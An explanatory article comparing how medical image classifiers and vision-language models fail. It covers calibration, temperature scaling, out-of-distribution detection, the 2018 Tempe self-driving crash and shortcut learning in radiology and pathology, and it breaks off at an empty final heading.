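# How image and speech classifiers fail, how language models fail, and which are more dependable for perception and diagnosis

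## Classifiers and language models: what each computes and how each can be wrong

A classifier is a program that gives each input, such as a photograph, sound recording or medical scan, one or more labels from a list its developers fixed in advance. A language model generates text of any length, one small piece at a time. If it also takes images as input, it is called a vision-language model. Radiology has had classifiers for about a decade. Vision-language models that write a whole report came later, and both are now options for some of the same work.

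Both make mistakes. Which mistakes are possible depends on what each system computes, and one chest radiograph is enough to show the difference.

### From a radiograph to a label

Suppose the radiograph shows a pleural effusion, fluid between the lung and the chest wall. hChestXR, a commercial classifier from the Turkish company HeviAI, checks for seven findings: effusion, air around the lung (pneumothorax), partial collapse (atelectasis), nodule or mass, consolidation or opacity, pulmonary edema, and fracture. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 940 patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria.

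Most such systems are discriminative classifiers. From labelled examples they learn p(y | x), the probability of each label y given the input x. A neural network reduces the pixels to one raw score per label, a formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a threshold turns each probability into a decision. Where exactly one label can be true, the formula is the softmax:

p(y = k | x) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

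Here zₖ is the raw score of label k, and the sum runs over the whole list. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. The shares always add up to 100%, which is wrong for a chest film, since a patient can have an effusion and a fracture together, or neither. The network in *Anatomy-Guided Hybrid CNN–ViT Model with Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* therefore applies a separate sigmoid to each of fourteen chest findings:

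p(finding k | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−zₖ))

The same three scores now become 88%, 73% and 50%, and each applies to only one finding. hChestXR also reports its seven findings side by side and marks a finding positive at 0.50 or above. Calibration is a separate property, which concerns whether findings scored at 88% are present 88% of the time.

### From a radiograph to a report

A vision-language model starts from the same pixels. In the usual design, which Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024), in *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, describe, an image encoder turns the picture into numerical features and a small connecting network passes these to a language model. The language model then produces tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.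 The probability of a whole report is the product of the steps:

p(text | x) = Πₜ p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, x)

Here wₜ is the t-th token, and x is the image and the instruction. Each factor depends on the tokens before it, so once the report contains the word "left", the most likely continuations are about the left lung, even if the fluid is on the right.

The software still has to pick one token at each step. Sampling draws it at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with a 9% share comes up about one time in eleven. A setting called temperature, T, changes the odds by dividing every score before the softmax:

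p(token k) = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top token has a probability of 67% at a temperature of 1, 87% at 0.5 and 51% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%, so "temperature zero" means always choosing the most likely token. This removes random sampling, but the output can still differ between runs, as *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) notes for a translation step with GPT-4. The output can also still be false, because the most likely tokens may form a false sentence.

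### What each output permits

hChestXR can miss the effusion or mark a fracture that is not there. It cannot report emphysema, which is not among its seven labels, or invent a measurement, because it has no output for one. A model that writes reports can do both. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested five vision-language models on the radiographs of 478 emergency patients in Seoul, without earlier films or clinical history. Three radiologists checked the reports for hallucination, which the team defined as content that nobody could derive from a single frontal image, such as a comparison with a previous scan, a reference to a side view or a lesion size. They found it in 0.3% of the reports from AIRead, a commercial model, and in 5.4% to 17.4% of those from the other four. Two of the researchers hold posts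 at the company that makes AIRead. The definition excludes errors such as a false effusion, so the rates cover only part of what a report can get wrong.

A model with an open vocabulary can still fail to report conditions it is able to name. The five models wrote "emphysema" for only 2.4% to 20.2% of the patients whose CT scans showed it. None reported any of the ten cases of miliary nodules, which are tiny spots scattered across the lungs. Radiographs show both conditions poorly, which explains some of these misses.

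A language model can write anything, so it has the useful ability to object to a question. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, replaced every radiograph with a photograph of a cat and asked 1,852 yes-or-no questions about chest findings. Their classifier, a simple statistical model on top of a radiology image encoder, could answer only Yes or No, and it answered Yes to 84.0% of the questions. Gemma-4-26B, a general-purpose vision-language model, declined to answer 1,599, nearly always with the words "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest".

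That advantage is real but unreliable. When the researchers substituted random noise for the cat, Gemma declined only 840 times. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical vision-language model, answers Yes whatever the picture. In an example from *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), the small model Gemma3-4B was given a blank image, asked about the left lung, and reported consolidation. In *MedObvious*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) measured the skill more widely by showing 17 vision-language models small grids of medical images in which one panel might not belong. The best model averaged 63.2% and a human expert 88.4%. Qwen3-VL-8B recognised only 2.9% of the faultless grids as faultless. All 17 models date from early 2026 or before, and many are small, so the scores probably understate what the largest systems of late 2026 can do. A classifier's developer can also add a label for unusable images, but the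 classifier can then make only that one objection.

### Counting the errors

In the test of hChestXR, the radiologists used a CT scan taken within two days of the radiograph to determine whether a patient had a pleural effusion. They counted an effusion only if it was also visible on the radiograph.

| | Effusion present | Effusion absent |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier positive | 166 | 99 |
| Classifier negative | 31 | 644 |

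Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the classifier flags: 166 of 197, or 84%. Specificity is the share of negative cases that it clears: 644 of 743, or 87%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two, 85.5%. Plain accuracy, the share of all 940 answers that are right, is 86%, so the choice between the two accuracy measures makes little difference for effusion.

It matters a great deal for pneumothorax, which only 21 of the 940 patients had. The classifier found 19 of them and raised 21 false alarms, which gives an accuracy of 97.6%. A program that answered No every time would score 97.8%. Balanced accuracy correctly ranks the classifier higher, at 94% against 50%. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) lists limitations of balanced accuracy too. Quite different pairs of sensitivity and specificity can give the same value, and it ignores the positive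 predictive value, the share of positive outputs that are correct, which was 19 in 40 for pneumothorax.

All these figures apply to a single threshold. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) argues that the threshold should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. Its example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A surgeon who operates extensively when the risk is 10% or more accepts up to nine needless extensive operations for each needed one. That is reasonable only if operating extensively on a malignant tumour does about nine times as much good as a needless extensive operation does harm.

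Researchers use the AUROC to judge the scores without choosing a threshold. It is the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect; ADNEX reaches 0.91. Because only the order of the scores matters, Van Calster and colleagues point out, dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although no patient would then reach the 10% threshold. A high AUROC therefore shows that a good threshold may exist, but not whether anyone is using it.

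A classifier can also do better in one place than another. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use, such as different scanners, patients or ways of taking the picture. Across the four hospitals, sensitivity for effusion ranged from 69% to 91% and specificity from 81% to 95%. Basar and colleagues decline to name a cause, and for the rarer findings, the counts at single hospitals were too small to identify one.

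The positive predictive value for effusion varied far more, from 14% to 89%, but much of that variation reflects how common effusions were at each hospital. They were present in 4% of patients at one hospital and 33% at another. If sensitivity and specificity stayed at their overall values, that difference alone would raise the positive predictive value from about 22% to about 76%.

### Where the contrast blurs

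At each step, a language model is a classifier whose labels are the tokens in its vocabulary, and it uses the same softmax formula as an image or speech classifier. Unlike those classifiers, it then adds the token it chose to its input and classifies again, hundreds of times for a long report.

A language model stopped after one token is a classifier. In *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*, Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026) asked MedGemma-27B, Google's medical vision-language model, yes-or-no questions and recorded the probabilities of the two answers before the model generated any text. Their score is p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)), a softmax over two labels. Choosing the more likely answer is equivalent to using a threshold of 0.5.

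When asked whether a chest radiograph was free of findings, the model answered No for every image at the 0.5 threshold, so it recognised none of the normal ones. Its AUROC was still 0.921, because normal films tended to score higher than abnormal ones, though far below 0.5. With a threshold of 0.005, which the team chose on separate data, the model recognised 94.5% of normal films and flagged 69.6% of abnormal ones. A user who saw only the written answers would have concluded that the model could not tell normal films from abnormal ones.

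The word "generative" can also mislead, because it applies to some classifiers. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) gives the standard definition: a generative classifier learns the joint probability p(x, y) of inputs and labels, and uses Bayes' rule to find the most likely label. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, built text classifiers of this kind from the same type of network that chatbots use. For each label, their network multiplies token probabilities to get the probability of the input text, then picks the label that makes the text most probable. Such a system outputs only labels, so, like hChestXR, it cannot invent a lesion size.

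### Architecture, training data and use

A classifier may do better or worse than a language model at a task for at least three reasons. The two may differ in architecture (the parts of the network and how they connect), in training data, or in how people use them, such as whether they supply a list of labels or tune the threshold. In published comparisons, all three often differ at once.

Zhang and colleagues tested how use and training each affect the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model that was already modest in 2024. They used ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object. When asked in free text what was in the picture, LLaVA named the right class 22.8% of the time. When the researchers instead computed the probability of each class name and took the highest, accuracy rose to 35.3%, with no change to the model. They then trained the small network that connects LLaVA's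 image encoder to its language model, using ImageNet's training images and the class names as text to generate, and accuracy reached 85.7%. An ordinary classifier added to the same image encoder and trained on the same images reached 85.2%.

On this task, the training data explained most of the gap and the architecture almost none. Before the extra training, LLaVA scored 82.7% on classes that its training data mentioned more than 10,000 times and 3.0% on classes with fewer than ten mentions. Training on ImageNet alone made the model worse at questions that required knowledge about the objects, but mixing in its original training data avoided this.

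*Evaluating Federated Vision-Language and Vision-Only Models for Privacy-Aware Breast Cancer Imaging* (2026) compared an image-text model with a version that kept the same encoder but replaced the text half with a plain classifier. When both were trained on the task, the text half brought no corresponding gain in accuracy. It might still help where there are no training examples, which the study did not test.

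The choice of threshold alone can determine which model scores higher. In *Does Bigger Mean Better?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared a small classifier trained to detect pneumonia with BiomedCLIP, a model that matches medical images to phrases and had not been trained for the task. After they tuned BiomedCLIP's threshold, its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, was 0.884, compared with 0.880 for the classifier.

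Other results are harder to sort this way. In *LLM is Not All You Need*, Raval, Pandit and Upadhyay (2026) compared three systems on lung images in five categories. Gemini 2.5, given no training examples, matched ResNet-50, an established image classifier whose last layer they had trained on 560 images. A small Gemma 3 model did worst after a single pass through the training images. Gemini and Gemma are both vision-language models, so the type of model does not explain why one matched ResNet-50 and the other did worst. They differ in size, earlier training and how the researchers adapted them to the task, and a test on 160 images cannot separate the effects of these differences.

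## Confidence of classifiers on familiar and unfamiliar inputs

People act on a classifier's probabilities. A radiologist might accept a finding scored at 95% and look again at one scored at 60%, which makes sense only if higher-scored findings are wrong less often. When inputs resemble its training data, a network's probabilities may be too high or too low, but a simple correction usually fixes that. An input that fits none of the labels is harder to deal with, because every label it could be given is wrong.

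### Why an unfamiliar input still gets a label

Softmax probabilities always add up to 100% across a classifier's classes, with nothing reserved for "none of these". A network trained to recognize only cats, dogs and horses therefore divides the full 100% among those three, even for a photograph of a teapot.

The three shares can be unequal even for the teapot, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same 67%, 24% and 9% as scores of 2, 1 and 0. If the teapot produced the lower set because nothing in the picture looks like an animal, the low scores would be a useful warning, but the softmax discards that information. The teapot may also get a high score for "horse", since training used only animals and did not limit the network's scores for teapots.

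*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) explains that the ImageNet-O test set consists of pictures from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes that ResNet-50 nevertheless assigns to one of those classes with high confidence. A classifier with a separate sigmoid for each label can give every label a low score on such pictures, but it isn't guaranteed to.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It compares accuracy with confidence, which here means the probability of the label that the network picked. Researchers sort the predictions into groups of similar confidence, often 15 of them, and average the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

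ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in group m, and n is the total. Suppose the network makes 100 predictions, 60 at a confidence of 0.9 and 40 at 0.6. If it gets 48 of the first group right, an accuracy of 0.8, and 24 of the second, an accuracy of 0.6, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, or six percentage points.

The ECE does not show whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident. This network is overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.78 and an accuracy of 0.72. If the 60 predictions had a confidence of 0.7 instead, it would be underconfident with the same ECE. A classifier with a low ECE is also not necessarily useful. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues point out in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) that a predictor that outputs the base rate for every input can be perfectly calibrated. If 10% of patients have a disease, a program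 that classifies everyone as healthy with 90% confidence has an ECE of zero and never finds a case.

### Temperature scaling

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) did much to spread the belief that neural networks are overconfident. The paper compared a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The ResNet was more accurate, but its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 16.5%, against 4.9% for the older network.

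One proposed but unproven explanation for this overconfidence is that training encourages it. Training minimises a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label. This penalty is 0.105 at a probability of 90% and 0.010 at 99%, so a large network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still lower the penalty by raising its confidence. According to this explanation, the network is then also too confident on new images, where it makes more mistakes. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the penalty on those images rose.

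Temperature scaling corrects this after training:

1. Leave the network as it is, and collect labelled images that it did not train on.
2. Record the raw scores that it gives each image.
3. Divide all the scores by a number T, apply the softmax, and compute the average penalty. Repeat with other values of T and keep the one with the lowest average.
4. Divide the scores of every later image by that T.

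A temperature T above 1 lowers the top probability and a T below 1 raises it, as in a language model, but the classifier does not sample its label. Changing T keeps the labels in the same order, so accuracy does not change.

On the 110-layer ResNet, temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5% to 1.3% by adjusting a single number, T. A more flexible correction with roughly ten thousand adjustable numbers raised the ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted a small set of images. However, temperature scaling relies on later images resembling the ones used to choose T.

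### Newer networks and changed conditions

Image classifiers are no longer all overconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three older classifiers (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) with three they call current (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA), whose designs date from 2022 and 2023. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer ones were underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time, more often than its probabilities implied. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was more than twice that of the less accurate Vision Transformer, but temperature scaling removed most of this error.

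| Study | Network | Test images | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| Hekler and colleagues | Vision Transformer | ImageNet | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| Hekler and colleagues | ConvNeXt | ImageNet | 9.4% | 1.6% |

The newer networks' calibration also held up better under distribution shift. On ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs that other researchers collected using the original ImageNet procedure, their ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points, while the older networks' ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1. The team found the same difference when they added blur, fog, noise and 16 other kinds of damage to the pictures at five levels of severity.

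Some of this robustness comes from two errors cancelling out. Shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which offsets the error of a network that starts out underconfident. Temperature scaling on clean images removes that initial underconfidence, so it no longer offsets the effect of shift. At the two highest levels of damage, EVA's ECE was 1.8 and 3.4 points higher with temperature scaling than without it.

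The advantage also disappeared when Hekler and colleagues retrained the networks on photographs of skin lesions and then damaged the test images. ECE rose with the error rate in every design, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. The researchers conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from training, particularly earlier training on huge numbers of similar pictures, and not from the architecture. Their six networks differ in both training and architecture, so the experiment cannot fully separate the two effects.

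In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) focused on remedies. They trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner, tissue slides with different staining and wildlife photographs from new places. For a single network, the most consistent remedy was temperature scaling in which about 10% of the images used to choose T were photographs of textures unrelated to the task. Under shift, it did at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for the purpose. The likely reason is that images that fit no label push T up, which lowers the network's confidence on all inputs. That would also explain why calibration on familiar images often got worse.

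Without the texture photographs, classifiers that started from foundation models, large networks already trained on broad collections of images, were better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch. Averaging the outputs of three networks also improved calibration, most of all when the researchers applied temperature scaling to each network before averaging. In these ensembles, adding the texture photographs often made calibration worse.

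The two teams disagree about the value of recalibration. Hekler and colleagues warn that it can do harm under severe shift and suggest that the choice of network may matter more. Roschewitz and colleagues found that it still helped under shift, even for classifiers built on foundation models. The disagreement comes partly from the methods and partly from the tests. Hekler's team chose T on clean images only, while Roschewitz's team needed the textures to get its best single-network results. The harm appeared on web photographs, for which the newer networks were ideally prepared, while half of the eight tasks in the other study were medical. The 420-model study is probably the better guide for a hospital, and the skin-lesion results point to the same conclusion.

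Lehmann and colleagues trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 image encoders and tested them on satellite images with simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur. On clean images, average accuracy was 84% and the ECE was about 4%. Accuracy fell to 34% under moderately heavy cloud and to 15% under the heaviest cloud, where the ECE ranged from 32% to 82% depending on the encoder. Nearly all the classifiers had become overconfident. Encoders trained on satellite images became more overconfident than those trained on everyday photographs, so earlier training on relevant images does not guarantee reliable confidence.

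The encoders' calibration ranking on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking on cloudy ones, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles restored calibration under cloud. Each ensemble consisted of five simple classifiers on one shared encoder, so its members varied less than three separately trained networks would. That may be why ensembles failed here but helped in the 420-model study.

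### Detecting inputs of no known kind

Temperature scaling cannot identify an input that belongs to none of the known classes, because it applies the same correction to every input. Out-of-distribution detection adds a separate score for how well the input fits any of those classes. If the score falls below a threshold, the software can abstain and pass the case to a person.

The simplest score is the highest softmax probability, which has the weakness described above. The energy score works on the raw scores instead:

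energy score = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

It gives 2.4 for raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, and −7.6 for −8, −9 and −10, so it keeps the warning that the softmax discards. A further group of methods trims the network's internal activations before computing a score of this kind. Others measure distance. They take the features φ, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its last layer, and compare them with the average features μₖ of each class in the training data:

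distance = minₖ (φ − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ − μₖ)

The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from the nearest class. It uses the covariance matrix S, which describes how much the training images vary within their classes, to give less weight to deviations in directions where images of the same class already differ a lot. A large distance suggests an unfamiliar input.

Researchers judge these scores by AUROC, which here is the chance that a familiar image scores as more familiar than an unfamiliar one. They also report the false positive rate at 95% (FPR@95), which is the share of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold lets 95% of familiar images through.

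A detector that works on one network can fail on another. In the comparison in *DAVIS* (Hassan, 2026), ASH-S, which trims activations, reached an AUROC of 92.7% on DenseNet-121 but only 54.9%, little better than guessing, on EfficientNet-b0, where it let through 99% of unfamiliar images at the 95% setting. The highest softmax probability gave an AUROC of between 82% and 83% on both networks, so this cruder method was the safer choice for anyone who could not first test ASH-S on their own network.

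Published scores can also be too high when a detector is fitted to examples of unfamiliar images and then tested on other images from the same collection. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, repeated such tests but left the whole test collection out of the fitting. With ImageNet as the familiar data, the average AUROC of a detector fitted to the network's features dropped from 98.9% to 91.7%. A score not fitted to unfamiliar images reached 89.1%, so about three quarters of the fitted detector's apparent advantage over it disappeared. With CIFAR-100, the fitted detector fell from 94.5% to 74.7%, below the unfitted score's 80.8%. The fitted detector had learned to recognise the particular collection instead of unfamiliarity in general. The common practice of choosing a single constant on a separate validation collection did not inflate the results.

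The hardest recent test uses mislabelled images from ImageNet itself. Rozumnyi and colleagues reviewed 2,597 validation images to which an earlier relabelling project had assigned no class. They kept 655 that clearly showed something outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (a freshwater fish) labelled as an electric ray. They ran 21 detectors on eight classifiers trained or adapted for ImageNet. The best pairing, a linear classifier on the large image encoder DINOv3-7B with a version of the Mahalanobis distance, had an FPR@95 of 64.4%. The team also tried models that match images to text, but no combination got below 51%.

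These images are unusually difficult because people had originally mislabelled them, and more than half show a close relative of a known class, such as another breed or species. For the best supervised methods, the FPR@95 was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO, another recent test set. A detector may therefore reject most images that look unlike any known class and still accept most of those that closely resemble one.

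### The 2018 crash in Tempe

Recognising that an object is unknown helps only if the rest of the system responds sensibly. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the impact. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), begins the account 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the radar first detected her and the car was travelling at 44 mph.

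| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
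| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The classifier kept changing the object's label and never labelled it a pedestrian. The software around the classifier made this error far more dangerous. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. It could not detect movement from a single position, so it kept going back to predicting that the object was not moving. When a label lasted long enough to give a path, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its human operators for that.

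The crash could have been avoided without a correct label. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver who braked as hard as possible within 3.5 seconds of the first detection would have stopped in time. Software that had kept the woman's earlier positions could have detected that something was moving across the road towards the car's lane.

When the software did detect the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried about false alarms and violent, needless manoeuvres. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Hard braking could not prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, hitting the woman at 39 mph.

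Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, because the two radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming its sensors worked ideally. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

That left the operator to prevent the crash, but the operator was streaming a video on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one the previous autumn. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight.

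Uber then changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, to account for people crossing anywhere, and to brake without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Because the classification had also improved, the simulation cannot show whether keeping her earlier positions would have been enough by itself.

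## Misleading cues, changed conditions and the test of generative classifiers

The classifier in the Tempe crash gave wrong labels, but a classifier can also give correct labels for the wrong reason, and people may not notice until conditions change. Doctors treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, so many radiographs labelled "pneumothorax" show a drain. A network that learns to detect drains will do well on those radiographs but miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. The drain is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means.

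### How training rewards a shortcut

Training minimises a logarithmic penalty that depends only on the probability the network gives the right label, regardless of where in the image the evidence comes from. Suppose half the training images show a disease, and a marker in the corner of the film agrees with the label 90% of the time. A network that gives both labels 50% on every image has an average penalty of 0.69. A network that uses only the marker, and gives 90% to the label it indicates, has an average penalty of 0.33. If the marker is easier to detect than the disease, the network will probably learn to use the marker first.

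The network could still gain by learning to recognise the disease, because the marker is wrong for one image in ten. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) explain why it often fails to do so. With two labels, each image's correction to the raw scores is proportional to 1 minus the probability that the network gives the right label, so the correction shrinks fiftyfold as that probability rises from 50% to 99%. Once the network is confident about the images that the marker gets right, it learns almost nothing more from them. A large network can then memorise the remaining images one by one, bringing the training error close to zero without learning much about the disease.

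### The pneumonia classifier that could recognise the hospital

The best-known medical case comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018). They trained DenseNet-121, a standard image classifier, on chest radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital. Its AUROC for pneumonia was 0.931 on new patients from those two institutions and 0.815 on patients from a third hospital network, in Indiana. With the threshold set in each test to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, the classifier wrongly flagged 29% of the radiographs without pneumonia from the training institutions and 77% of those from Indiana.

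The higher AUROC was misleading because pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films but only 1.2% of the NIH films. In the combined test set, about nine in ten pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about eight in ten of the other films came from NIH. A program that used only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, would therefore have an AUROC of 0.861. When the researchers tested the classifier on each hospital's films separately, so that knowing the hospital could not help, its AUROC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

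A network that the team trained to tell the hospitals apart correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH films and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai films. Technicians place a metal token on the patient to mark left or right, and the tokens differed between hospitals, but the network could identify the hospital without them. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

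This shows that a network could use the hospital as a cue. To test whether the pneumonia classifier did, the team built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set 5% of all patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied. The classifier relied more on the hospital when it was a more useful cue. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUROC was 0.739 at the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

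The natural comparison is weaker evidence than this experiment. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the plausible range around its 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai films also counted pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility, so the definition of pneumonia differed somewhat between hospitals. Classifiers that the team trained at a single hospital had smaller drops in performance in Indiana, and neither drop was statistically significant.

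Even a classifier trained at a single hospital can learn shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable radiographs taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency radiographs with black and white inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

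### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained the same DenseNet-121 design and a vision transformer on NIH radiographs, then tested them on radiographs from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Ranking suffered much less from the change of hospital than in 2018. DenseNet's average AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. The rise was probably because panels of five radiologists had labelled the Hanoi films, while software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports.

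The thresholds chosen for DenseNet at NIH did not transfer well to Stanford. Its sensitivity for pulmonary edema was 42% at NIH but 0.8% at Stanford, and its sensitivity for an enlarged heart fell from 41% to 14%. The AUROC for both findings stayed above 0.82, so a new threshold would have recovered much of the loss. Sensitivity rose for other findings, so each hospital got a different mix of errors. Shortcuts may not be the cause, since Stanford's patients were older and more of its X-rays were taken from the front, as is common when a patient cannot stand.

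The same team tested saliency maps, a popular safeguard that colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output, so that a radiologist can see whether the classifier used the wrong part. On Stanford films, the peak of DenseNet's map fell inside the abnormal area 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for radiologists asked to mark a point. The team then tested whether the map's concentration on the chest could identify wrong outputs. It could not at NIH, and although it gave some information about DenseNet's errors in Hanoi, adding it to a confidence-based error detector fitted at NIH made the detector worse there. Maps concentrated on the chest went with slightly more errors at NIH but fewer in Hanoi. The classifier's confidence was a better guide. Keeping only the more confident half of DenseNet's positive findings in Hanoi cut the share that were false from 57% to 42%.

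Other imaging studies mostly report that performance falls outside the training hospitals, by widely varying amounts. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review from 2025, found lower performance on outside data in all six studies it covered. In one, specificity fell from 94% to 70% when the model was tested on older trauma patients. In another, accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 91.1%. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, from 2026, found that only 18.8% of the studies it covered had tested their models on outside data.

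In pathology, where networks examine images of stained tissue, the hospital an image came from is still easy to identify from the networks' features. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten foundation models. For each image, it checked whether the 50 images that the model represented as most similar tended to share its cancer type or its medical centre. Cancer type had the stronger influence in only one model, Virchow2. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) adds that, for nine of the ten models, a simple test could identify the medical centre from the model's features with 93% to 99% accuracy. It also describes a later analysis of 20 models, in which those trained on more data tended to be more robust but none was fully robust.

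Here too, the presence of a cue does not prove that a classifier uses it, as *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out. It also warns that removing all trace of the hospital can do harm, because hospitals differ in how ill their patients are. The ten-model study did find that classification errors tended to follow similarities between images from the same centre, which suggests that the models rely on such cues. Further training can reduce the problem. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses images of the same tissue under several stains and scanners, from which a model can learn to ignore the differences. But averages can hide what remains of the problem. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) found that even in models where biology dominated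 for the typical image, it did not dominate for some images.

Classifiers can also rely on biological shortcuts. Dawood and colleagues at the University of Warwick studied networks that predict molecular markers of cancer from tissue images. CLP Magazine reports that they used more than 8,000 patient samples from four kinds of cancer and found that accurate networks often relied on correlations between markers. If two markers usually occur together, a network can predict one by detecting signs of the other, and it will fail on patients who have only one of them, even if the scanner and hospital stay the same.

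### Measuring the effect of changed conditions

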